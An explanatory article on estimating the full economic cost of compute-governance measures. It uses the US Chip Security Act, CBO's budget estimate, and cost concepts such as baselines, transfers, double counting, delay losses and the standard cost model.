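# The full economic cost of compute-governance measures: how to estimate and compare it

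## Compute-governance measures and who pays for them

Compute governance means controlling artificial intelligence through the computing power used to train or run AI models. This computing power, called "compute", is measured in operations, chip-hours or number of chips. Governments can track chips and withhold them, so they can use chips to find out who is building powerful models or to stop certain buyers from building them. Every such measure uses up staff time, money or computing output, and who loses what depends heavily on the measure.

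Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the usual case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Governments can restrict access to chips far more easily than access to algorithms. Compute is also measurable, since inspectors can count chips and developers can count operations. A handful of companies, sometimes just one, dominate several steps of the supply chain, so rules for a few suppliers affect nearly everyone who trains models at scale.

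The same researchers acknowledge drawbacks, some of which directly affect cost. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, so a legal threshold set in operations becomes outdated. AlphaFold 2, a protein-folding model with superhuman performance, took fewer than 10²³ operations, well under the thresholds lawmakers have set for large models. Giving more people access to information about computing also raises the chance of a leak, and a leaked trade secret costs someone money even though no one is billed for it.

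### Reporting, attestation and detection

Under a reporting measure, a firm tells a government what computing power it has, uses or sells, and the government mostly accepts the report without checking it. The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example in force. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to document the compute used to train them. Once a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, or the company knows that it will, the company has two weeks to notify the European Commission.

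American reporting duties are lighter. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to determine which developers must publish safety documents and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to report the compute itself. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports on very large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized its proposed reporting rule. Proposals to make cloud companies check who is renting large amounts of compute, much as banks check their customers, also count as reporting measures.

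Attestation takes its evidence from the hardware. A chip holds a secret key and signs a statement about its identity, its state or the work it has done, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Delay-based location verification, which legislators call "ping-based", works this way:

1. A landmark server, meaning a server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number.
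2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has come from at most 1,000 kilometres away: five milliseconds out, five back.

A slow network makes that circle larger than necessary, but it can't make a distant chip look close, as long as nobody has copied the key out of the chip.

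Detection measures aim to find what nobody has declared. In the simplest case, an inspector walks through a data centre and checks the number of chips against the purchase records. Some evidence is also available without a visit. Heim and colleagues point out that a cluster serving users needs constant internet traffic, while one training a model typically reads its data from local storage, so traffic records give some indication of how a cluster is being used.

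### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, an American anti-smuggling bill, is a good test case for costing because it draws on all three families. Exporters already need a licence to send advanced AI chips abroad, and the bill's backers want proof that the chips stay in their licensed locations. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handled the bill, wanted confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

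Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in May 2025. Mast's committee approved it on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government (2026) reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* that the case gave the bill new urgency. By July lawmakers were moving to fold it into the annual defence bill along with two other China measures. Chow (2026) reported the Chinese government's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

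The defence bill is a good vehicle for chip restrictions because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and he agreed to the additions on 3 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Reuters). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) traces some of its language to the Chip Security Act. On 9 December the Act was close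 to becoming law, and Reuters expected a House vote as early as that week.

The details here come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version drafted in June for insertion in the defence bill. Negotiators have since softened at least one companion measure, so this wording may have changed too. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement covers AI chips for data centres, but not central processing units, network switches or any chips inside the United States. Four kinds of mechanism would qualify.

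| Mechanism | What happens | Family | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audits or inventories | Auditors periodically check the chips at the buyer's approved site | Detection | Auditors and data-centre operators |
| Company certification | A US-headquartered firm, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable periodically confirms that it can account for every chip | Reporting | The firm that controls the chips |
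| Delay-based location verification | A trusted landmark server times replies from secure software or firmware | Attestation | Chipmakers, landmark-server operators and data-centre operators |
| Anything else Commerce accepts | A method, or a combination, shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination | Any | Depends on the method |

The terms here are easy to confuse. Huizenga's text calls the company's statements "attestations", while an earlier redraft from July 2025, also titled *Chip Security Act* (2025), called them "certifications". "Certifications" is the better word because a company, not a chip, signs the legal statement that it complies.

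Certification probably has lower paperwork costs than the other options, but a US firm that wants to use it must show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips through operation, repair and disposal. A large cloud company that runs its own data centers already does most of this, while a firm that leases hardware to others might have to change how it does business.

Huizenga's bill would not direct Commerce to require some expensive measures, namely a kill switch or any location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware. The bill deals with where chips are and hardly at all with what they compute. The markup in the July 2025 redraft still mentioned "workload verification methods", but the phrase was gone by June 2026.

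### Why an open menu needs a cost comparison

Rehman (2026) observes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that any one of the four options is enough to satisfy the Act, and that Commerce chooses which. Commerce could also set different mechanisms for different regions and parties, so the Act has no single cost. Auditing every foreign site twice a year could cost a very different amount from certifying American cloud companies and requiring pings for everyone else.

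The measures would also provide different kinds of evidence. A certification is about as reliable as the word of the firm behind it. An audit shows which equipment was in the racks that day. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the text calls only for "periodic" audits, and an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Each ping sets a new limit on how far away a chip can be, but doesn't show who is using it.

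Choosing the cheapest measure can leave most losses undetected, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a site has lost a rack of chips. Certification costs $10,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the loss, while an audit costs $60,000 and has a six-in-ten chance. Both work out at $100,000 per loss found. But certification alone would miss nine losses in ten, so it is unsuitable for a government that can't accept that miss rate.

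Huizenga's version would require the Commerce Department to begin an assessment on the day of enactment, analyse the potential costs, and recommend mechanisms that are effective, technically feasible and "cost-effective". The department would report to Congress within 210 days and publish proposed regulations within 270, which could leave as little as 60 days to dispute the cost estimates. The text does not define "cost-effective" or list the costs that the first analysis must cover.

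The instructions for a later round of assessments, due from the second year, are better. They would require Commerce to consider lost chip performance and new security holes among the costs, and to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale. A mechanism is poor value if it is expensive for the industry but cheap for a smuggler to defeat, and an estimate of compliance costs alone would not show this.

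### The payers

Six groups bear the costs of compute-governance measures. One company can belong to several groups. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and rents out computing power.

- Chipmakers write and maintain the software or firmware for attestation, protect the keys, and may lose sales to foreign rivals whose chips come without the obligation. In Huizenga's text this means the firms that design chips, such as Nvidia, since firms that only fabricate them are exempt. Whether designers can do what the bill needs is itself in dispute. The industry's trade association has called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", while a co-sponsor says that Nvidia privately told him it could manage, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).
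- Data-centre operators keep inventories, host auditors, install software and let its signals out through their security systems.
- AI developers count their training compute and file notices. If a measure slows their chips, they also wait longer for results or buy more hardware.
- Cloud customers prove who they are and pay whatever their provider passes on. They could soon have more to do. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the defence bill would also make Commerce set a licence requirement for remote access to AI chips. Heim and colleagues would confine identity checks to direct buyers of large amounts of compute, which would spare ordinary users almost entirely.
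- Regulators write the rules, read the filings and chase the discrepancies. For the Chip Security Act this falls mostly on Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security.
- Foreign governments get American audits and American location checks on their own soil. Some have data-localisation or privacy laws that conflict with sending such information abroad, and Huizenga's text tells Commerce to work out how its regulations would apply there. Officials on both sides would spend time on that.

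The company that implements a compute-governance measure often doesn't bear the final cost. A chip designer with few competitors, for example, can raise its chip prices to cover its engineering costs. The data centre that buys the chips then charges its cloud customers more, and they charge their own users more. An analyst who adds the designer's engineering costs to the customers' higher prices counts the same money twice.

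Not all of this spending exists because of a law. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that foreign "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) would have to run Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that can keep track of chips so that the US government can audit them. If Nvidia does this whatever Congress decides, the tracking belongs to the baseline, meaning what firms and governments would do without the measure, and only costs beyond the baseline count against the Act. But Nvidia made the announcement while Congress was close to requiring something similar, so it is hard to tell how much of the plan would survive if the bill failed.

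### The state of the evidence

Nobody appears to have published a complete model of what any of these measures would cost, one that includes every payer and counts delay and lost output as well as staff time, though there are partial official and academic estimates. For the Chip Security Act, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the extra federal spending at $12 million over 2026–2031. That would pay for about ten more staff at Commerce, and it doesn't indicate what chipmakers, data centres or their customers would spend. If the defence bill becomes law before the end of December with Huizenga's timetable intact, Commerce's analysis will reach Congress by the end of July 2027. Anyone who needs a total sooner has to add up estimates of its parts.

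## What counts in the full economic cost

The full economic cost of a measure is the value of everything that anyone gives up because of it. This includes people's time, the output they lose and the delays they face.

People also use the word "cost" for narrower things. A budget cost is what a government spends, an accounting cost is what a firm enters in its books, and a price is what a buyer pays a seller. All of these can differ greatly from the full economic cost, even for something as simple as free software.

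Suppose a data-centre operator installs a free program that lists the chips in its racks and flags any that go missing (the figures are invented). The operator has 20 sites, and installation at each site takes 40 hours of an engineer's time, worth $100 an hour. The program's price and the government's budget cost are both zero. The operator's books barely change, because its engineers draw the same salaries whatever they work on. But the full economic cost is 20 × 40 × $100, or $80,000, because the engineers would otherwise have spent those 800 hours on other useful work.

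A price can overstate the cost too. If only two firms have clearance to audit chip sites, they might charge $50,000 for a visit that uses up $35,000 of staff time, travel and equipment. The other $15,000 moves from the operator to the auditor without using up any resources.

### The cost list

A usable list of costs covers every payer and records whether each cost arises once or every year, and whether a government or a private firm pays it first. It separates administrative costs, which come from gathering, keeping and submitting information, from substantive compliance costs, which come from changing products, facilities or operations. It also separates the direct costs of carrying out or enforcing the measure from indirect costs, which come from how other people react or from something going wrong.

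| Item | One-off or recurring | Administrative or substantive | Who pays first | Direct or indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing firmware for location checks | One-off, then updates | Substantive | Private | Direct |
| Running landmark servers | Recurring | Substantive | Private or public | Direct |
| Counting chips and filing certifications | Recurring | Administrative | Private | Direct |
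| Changing leases so that the owner keeps control of its chips | Mostly one-off | Substantive | Private | Direct |
| Drafting the regulation | One-off | Neither | Public | Direct |
| Reading filings and chasing discrepancies | Recurring | Neither | Public | Direct |
| Sales lost to foreign chipmakers | Recurring | Neither | Private | Indirect |
| Damage from a flaw in the new firmware | An occasional loss | Neither | Both | Indirect |

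An analyst can't add one-off costs directly to recurring ones. The usual fix is an annualised cost, which spreads a one-off cost over a period as equal yearly payments at a stated discount rate. For a one-off cost *C*, a discount rate *r* and a period of *n* years, the yearly payment is *C* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that the firmware update for quick location checks would cost under $1 million, and that a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over five years, a one-off cost of $1 million comes to $218,000 a year at a 3% discount rate and $244,000 at 7%. So even the smallest server network would cost about ten times as much per year as the firmware. If each new generation of chips needs its own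 firmware, the firmware cost recurs with each generation.

Those are the two rates in the US government's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis. The White House budget office, OMB, replaced that guidance in 2023 and reinstated it in February 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025).

The period matters as much as the rate. OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* requires agencies to assume that a regulation lasts forever unless they can give a specific reason why it won't. Its example compares a permanent rule that costs $200 million a year with a one-year delay of a reporting requirement that saves $200 million. The two cancel out in the first year, but at a 7% discount rate the present value of the permanent rule's costs is about $2.9 billion, roughly fifteen times what the delay saves.

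### Baseline, transfers and double counting

Only costs beyond the baseline count, so an analyst has to subtract whatever a firm would have spent anyway. In an invented example, an operator already spends $400,000 a year on chip inventories, and a new law that requires more frequent counts raises that to $550,000. The law costs $150,000 a year. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of the bill's critics by a lobbying group that supports it, argues that operators already monitor the power use and temperature of each chip. If a location check runs over the same channel, the monitoring system is part of the baseline and only the cost of adding the check counts.

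The baseline is what would happen without the measure, which can differ from the present day. Nvidia's plan to require its Fleet Intelligence software would change the baseline for the Act, and so would a change in how quickly Commerce handles licences. An analyst therefore has to forecast the future both with and without the measure, and people who disagree about the cost often do so because they expect different baselines.

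The full economic cost excludes transfers, which move money from one party to another without using up resources. A fine is the standard example. When Commerce fines an exporter $10 million, the money goes to the Treasury, and the world has as many chips and engineer-hours as before. The hours that lawyers and investigators spend on the case do count as a cost, because they could have worked on something else. Subsidies are also transfers. Under Huizenga's June text, Commerce would "develop incentives" to get the industry to adopt tracking. A cash incentive would move money from taxpayers to chipmakers, and the cost would be the engineering that the chipmakers did in response.

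The cost depends on whose losses are counted. If a buyer in Malaysia drops Nvidia for a Chinese supplier, Nvidia's lost profit is a cost to the United States. For the world as a whole, much of that profit has moved to the Chinese supplier, and the loss is the difference in value to the buyer between the chip it wanted and the one it got, plus any difference in what the two cost to make. Full economic cost covers everyone, so strictly speaking it should be measured for the world as a whole. An American total is also useful, but it should be labeled separately.

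Double counting is the easiest mistake to make with compute because the supply chain is so long. Suppose a chip designer spends $50 million on tracking firmware and sells a million chips. It adds $50 to the price of each chip, so data centres pay $50 million more and charge their cloud customers $50 million more. If a government surveyed all three groups, each could correctly report that the measure had raised its costs by $50 million. Those reports add up to $150 million, but the true total is the $50 million of engineering work at the designer, which the cloud customers end up paying for in this example.

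The simplest way to avoid double counting is to count each resource once, at the point where somebody uses it up, and to work out separately who ends up poorer. If the designer adds $80 to the price instead of $50, the extra $30 million is a transfer from customers to its shareholders. If the higher price leads a small lab to buy fewer chips, the research it gives up is a new cost that the $50 million doesn't include. Double counting can also happen with performance overhead, the share of a chip's useful output lost to running a measure. An analyst can count either the lost output or the extra chips that replace it, but counting both doubles the figure.

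### The Congressional Budget Office estimate

The only official figure for the Chip Security Act is a good test of these definitions. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the budget effects of bills for Congress, published it on 1 May 2026 for the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved in March.

CBO got its staffing information from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. The ten extra employees would finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write the reports to Congress. CBO put their average pay and benefits at $240,000 a year.

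- 10 employees × $240,000 = $2.4 million a year
- $2.4 million × 5 years = $12 million

The period 2026–2031 covers six fiscal years, and six years at full strength would cost $14.4 million. CBO estimates $1 million in the first year, $2 million in each of the next four, and $3 million in the last. The low start makes sense because fiscal 2026 had only five months left when CBO published. That year has since ended without the bill becoming law, so the spending will start later than CBO's table shows.

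The $12 million belongs in the full economic cost because it pays for people's time and CBO counted only the work that the bill would add. It is a public, direct and mostly recurring cost. The figure is incomplete, though, because CBO did not estimate this spending after 2031 and the tracking duty has no end date. Ten people at the same pay would cost another $12 million by 2036.

The money also depends on a separate vote in Congress. If Congress passes the Act but doesn't fund the staff, the measure will look cheaper because its budget cost falls to zero, but existing licensing officers would have to do the work and exporters would wait longer.

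CBO's treatment of fines shows how a budget differs from an economic account. CBO expected slightly more people to face penalties under export law. The government records penalties as revenue and can spend part of them without a further vote, so CBO estimated the effect on the deficit, which was a reduction of less than $500,000. That is correct for a budget, but a full economic cost excludes the fines.

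CBO's estimate leaves out most of the private cost because of how the law defines a mandate. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires CBO to tell Congress when a bill's mandates would cost private firms more than a threshold, which was $214 million a year in 2026. But exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence, with no presumption that Commerce will grant one. CBO therefore treats any new licence condition as a term of that permission rather than a mandate, so what exporters spend on fitting and running the security mechanisms doesn't count toward the threshold.

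CBO did find one mandate. The bill would require firms that help make, sell or move the chips, but don't need a licence themselves, to answer Commerce's requests for information. CBO expected these firms to have the information at hand and concluded that the cost would stay under the threshold, but it didn't give a figure.

The summary table on the front page lists private-sector mandates as "Yes, Under Threshold." This means only that answering letters from Commerce would cost industry less than $214 million a year, not that the Act as a whole would. CBO could have published the same page whether exporters were going to spend $1 million or $1 billion on the mechanisms.

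CBO's estimate also leaves out the effects on trade. CBO expected the bill to lead Commerce to deny more licences, and a denied licence is usually a lost sale, but the estimate doesn't include the value of those sales. It also omits the time of foreign data-centre staff and foreign officials. The bill has Commerce consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, but CBO's calculation covers only Commerce staff. Under Huizenga's June text, Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, which isn't among the tasks CBO listed for the ten employees.

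CBO's job was to estimate the bill's effect on the federal budget, so none of this is an error. But anyone who quotes the $12 million as "the cost of the Chip Security Act" has mistaken a budget cost for a full economic cost.

### Indirect costs and the attribution test

Most of the political argument is about indirect costs: foreign buyers who go elsewhere, hackers who exploit the new software, and chips that arrive late. These costs are the hardest to estimate, and people often attribute them to the wrong cause. Before counting a loss as a cost of tracking, an analyst has to ask whether it came from tracking itself, from the export ban that tracking enforces, or from smugglers no longer being able to buy chips.

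Another measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, is about to make this harder. It is meant to stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If Nvidia's foreign sales drop in 2027, its accounts won't show how much of the drop came from the ban and how much from the tracking.

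Comparing three situations separates the causes. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Chips sold to lawful foreign buyers | Chips sold to smugglers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No export ban | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Export ban, no tracking | 700,000 | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| Export ban and tracking | 680,000 | 20,000 | 700,000 |

Chipmakers lose 200,000 sales to the ban, whether or not anyone tracks the chips. Tracking reduces sales by another 100,000, of which 80,000 are the sales to smugglers it was meant to prevent and 20,000 are sales to lawful buyers who went elsewhere. A critic who compares the top row with the bottom row would blame tracking for all 300,000 lost sales, fifteen times the number of lawful sales it prevented.

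Whether to count the 80,000 is a matter of judgement. Tracking caused those losses, so on a literal reading of the definition they count. But the government had already decided that these sales should not happen, so it would be odd to treat preventing them as a cost of tracking. The best course is to list them on a separate line so that readers can decide for themselves.

Sellers' losses from blocked sales could exceed all the other costs combined. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024. If tracking had stopped half of that, sellers would have lost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion in revenue that year, over a thousand times CBO's yearly figure of $2.4 million. Their actual loss would be smaller, because a chipmaker avoids the cost of making chips it doesn't sell. When chips are scarce, the chipmaker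 can sell the same chips to lawful customers and lose almost nothing.

### Lost sales and distrust

Critics worry most that lawful buyers will stop trusting American chips. SIA (2026), the chipmakers' trade association, warned in March that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven" features into law could undermine global trust in American semiconductors. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, predicted in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese firms would advertise their chips as free of tracking, and that friendly governments would have to choose between the faster product and the one they thought more private. Flynn considers the allies' existing worries about American technology unfounded, but unfounded worries can still lose sales.

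CSIS offers three precedents. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from the American F-35 fighter or reconsidered it, partly because they feared that the United States could control the jet through its software. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In the 1990s, the National Security Agency promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device that let the government read private communications, and European and Asian firms then sold alternatives by promoting their privacy.

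None of these cases comes close to measuring the effect. The F-35 buyers also complained about rising costs and wanted more strategic independence, so we don't know how much the software mattered. Chinese officials objected to the H20 when no tracking law existed and while Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor, which suggests that some of the distrust should be counted in the baseline. The Clipper chip is the closest case in spirit, but it was built to expose messages. The Action Fund replies that a location check would place a chip within about 50 miles and reveal nothing about its data or models.

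Supporters think the Act would increase sales. The Action Fund argues that a government without tracking must either block shipments to every region where smugglers operate or let the smuggling continue. With tracking, it says, the government could approve more exports to countries it now distrusts. In the first House version, the sponsors also looked forward to "streamlined and larger shipments" for partner countries. Six companies predicted more sales and faster export approvals when they wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

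This dispute is about the baseline. Tracking preserves sales if the government would otherwise block chip sales to half of Southeast Asia, but it can only put buyers off if the government would otherwise carry on as now. The supporters' argument also depends on a decision that the Act doesn't guarantee. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to send Congress any recommendations for looser controls on chips with tracking, but nobody has to act on them.

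None of the critics or supporters discussed here estimates how much lawful sales would rise or fall, though even a small change would far exceed the direct costs. Suppose, for illustration, that lawful foreign sales are $50 billion a year and half of that is profit. If distrust reduced those sales by 1%, chipmakers would lose $250 million in profit a year, many times what CSIS expects the firmware and servers to cost. If easier licensing increased sales by 1%, they would gain the same amount. For now, any estimate would have to be a range that extends some way on both sides of zero.

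Huizenga's text would require Commerce to assess foreign competition every year and allow it to waive the requirements. Before granting a waiver, Commerce would have to find that the requirements place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers haven't dealt with the problem of untracked foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A waiver could limit the losses from distrust, but many buyers would have signed with other suppliers by the time Commerce could meet these conditions.

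### Security flaws and exposed secrets

Any software that answers outside messages gives attackers something new to probe. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing about the 2025 version of the bill, warned that hackers who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism could use it to locate chips in military and government systems, or to disable them. Older chips might keep the flaw for years after it was fixed in newer ones. The group's worst case assumed that the government would later demand a kill switch, which Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require. Ordinary bugs are still a risk, even in the United States. The text exempts chips there, but if a chipmaker ships one version of its firmware worldwide, chips in American data centres will have the same bugs.

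The Action Fund answers that the check would use secure channels already in Nvidia's chips, run under the owner's control, and have no power to slow or stop a chip. This is a good argument that the risk is small, but some risk remains because the check would add new code.

An analyst can estimate the cost of this risk as an expected loss, which is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage. If an attack did $5 billion in damage, an invented figure, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year would cost $5 million a year and a one-in-a-hundred chance would cost $50 million. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth, so the estimate is mostly a guess. This cost is easier to attribute than lost sales, because the export ban doesn't put new code on anyone's chips and any added risk therefore comes from the tracking.

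Exposure of trade secrets is a separate risk because it can happen even when the system works as intended. A list of who holds which chips, and where, would help a rival work out how fast a cloud company is expanding. The Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data themselves and tell the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That is hard to reconcile with Huizenga's June text, under which Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip with its location and current end-user, and could require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information. Commerce wouldn't have to use these powers, but a cautious customer will take into account that it might.

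Commerce already learns a good deal about buyers and destinations from export licence applications, so the cost is the risk from the information that tracking adds, mainly more current chip locations. Some of the loss would again be a transfer, because a rival may win the contract that a cloud company loses over a leaked plan. The lasting damage is that firms invest less in plans they can't keep private.

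### Late shipments and slower research

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finally provides a proper model of the cost of delay. It estimates the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the United States over a twelve-year life, then models the effect of opening it late.

| Delay in opening | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million |
| 6 months | $353 million |
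| 1 year | $543 million |

The data centre is worth about $10 billion, so a year's delay reduces its value by more than 5%. A three-month delay at this site would cost almost fifteen times CBO's total for the Act. The researchers built the model for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to compare countries as locations for data centres, and they call its conclusions tentative.

Their figures also show that lost revenue is the wrong measure of what a delay costs. At full capacity, the data centre earns nearly $200 million a month, or almost $600 million over three months. In their model, a three-month delay reduces the data centre's lifetime value by less than a third of that, because opening late postpones much of the revenue and some of the spending. Adding the missing revenue to the fall in lifetime value would count the same loss twice.

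These numbers are for an American site, and the Act exempts chips in the United States, so for chip tracking they are only a proxy for the numbers at a foreign site. They also assume that the whole data centre opens late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute most delays to permits and power. A site in the United Arab Emirates takes around 22 months from approval to running chips. If the chips arrive two weeks late and the grid connection is two months late, the chips don't delay the opening any further, so their lateness adds no cost.

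The attribution test removes more, because exporters were already waiting for licences before the Act. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that staffing shortages in export control had raised fresh concerns about the competitiveness of American chips. If a licence takes 12 weeks now and would take 14 with the tracking rules, only the extra two weeks are attributable to the Act. At the model's three-month rate, those two weeks would cost about $27 million for a site of this size if nothing else was delaying it. If supporters are right that tracking speeds up approvals, this cost becomes a saving.

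The timetable could also delay shipments. CSIS criticised the original six-month deadline because major changes to a chip's design and manufacture usually take two to three years. Huizenga's June text allows a year and wouldn't have Commerce demand new hardware, which answers most of that objection. But the final regulation and the duty to use a mechanism have the same one-year deadline. If Commerce publishes on the last day, exporters could learn the final rules on the day they must comply, and any who had guessed wrong would have to hold back shipments. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia gave private assurances that it could build the tracking but never put them in writing, so it remains unclear how quickly it could do so. Rehman would still like Commerce to finish well before its deadlines, and waiting also does harm because smugglers keep buying in the meantime.

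The claim that tracking would slow AI research is weaker. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that the mechanisms would need extra components and power, that even slightly slower chips would hold back the most advanced models, and that constant monitoring would divert money from research and development. The ban on mandatory hardware changes rules out requiring extra components, at least for location checks. On slower chips, Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, beyond the Act's reach. The Action Fund compares a location check to temperature monitoring, which doesn't interfere with a chip's work.

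Counting diverted research money as a separate cost is mostly double counting. If a chip company moves ten engineers from a new product to tracking software, the direct cost already includes their time. The diversion adds to the total only if their work on the new product was worth more than their time costs. The amounts look small for the firmware alone. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at upwards of $500 million, so a $1 million firmware update is about 0.2% of that.

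Chinese labs that lose their supply of smuggled chips would do slower research too, and some of what they would have discovered might have been useful to everyone. That loss belongs on the separate line with the smugglers' purchases. It may be smaller than the number of chips suggests, because a lab that can't buy an American chip can often rent one from an American cloud company, as CSIS points out.

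## Estimating the cost of reporting and customer checks

Reporting rules and customer checks mainly use up the time of managers and lawyers. Their direct cost is easier to estimate than lost sales or late shipments, because an analyst can list the tasks, guess how long each one takes and multiply by a wage. This labour-time method, often called the "standard cost model", needs five numbers:

*yearly cost = firms affected × share that must act × hours per task × hourly wage with overheads × times per year*

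The share accounts for the baseline, since a firm that already does the work spends nothing extra. The wage includes overheads because employing someone for an hour costs more than their hourly pay.

Suppose a law makes 200 cloud firms file a report twice a year (all these figures are invented). Two in five already collect the information, so the law adds work for the other 60%. Each report takes them 30 hours at $120 an hour. The yearly cost is 200 × 0.6 × 30 × $120 × 2, or $864,000. Errors in the inputs multiply too, so if all five numbers were double their true values, the estimate would be 32 times the true cost.

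The cost of tasks that firms do only once needs to be annualised first. Over ten years, the formula given earlier multiplies the one-off cost by 0.142 at a 7% discount rate or 0.117 at 3%, so $10,000 becomes about $1,420 or $1,170 a year.

### The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers

The fullest official example is a US Commerce Department proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American firms that rent out raw computing power, and firms that resell it, to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

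Commerce split the work into seven tasks. The totals below are its yearly figures for the whole industry, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a 7% discount rate.

| Task | Staff time per firm | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | 12 hours, once | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Developing an identity-checking programme | 80 hours, once | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new foreign customers | 33 to 330 hours a year | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
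| Updating the programme | 36 to 104 hours, one to three times a year | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Certifying compliance | 13 to 29 hours a year | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | 130 hours, once | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports on resellers and training runs | 28 to 80 hours a year | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| **Total** | | **$276,633** | **$171,710,283** |

Commerce took average wages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and doubled them to cover benefits and overheads. That gave $118 an hour for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. The Congressional Budget Office's figure of $240,000 a year for a Commerce employee works out to about $115 an hour, so the doubled rates are plausible for office staff. The table includes no engineers, which matters later.

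In the high estimate for updates, for example, a manager spends 80 hours on each update ($9,440) and a lawyer spends 24 hours ($3,768), for a total of $13,208. Three updates a year would cost each firm $39,624, or $72.8 million a year across 1,837 firms.

Commerce's headline range was $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The two ends aren't quite comparable because the low figure uses a 3% discount rate and the high figure uses 7%. At 7%, the low figure would be $276,633. Commerce's annualisation factors, 0.114 at 3% and 0.133 at 7%, are also slightly smaller than the standard ones, which is consistent with firms making each payment at the start of the year. Neither choice makes much difference, because both affect only the one-off tasks, which are about 3% of the high total.

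### Where the 634-fold range comes from

The top of the headline range is 634 times the bottom, mostly because Commerce didn't know how many firms the rule would cover. Its low count was 25, a core group of cloud providers. Its high count added all 1,812 firms in the census category "telecommunications resellers", though Commerce acknowledged that most of them probably don't resell cloud computing and that it had no data on how many do. Going from 25 firms to 1,837 multiplies the cost by 73.

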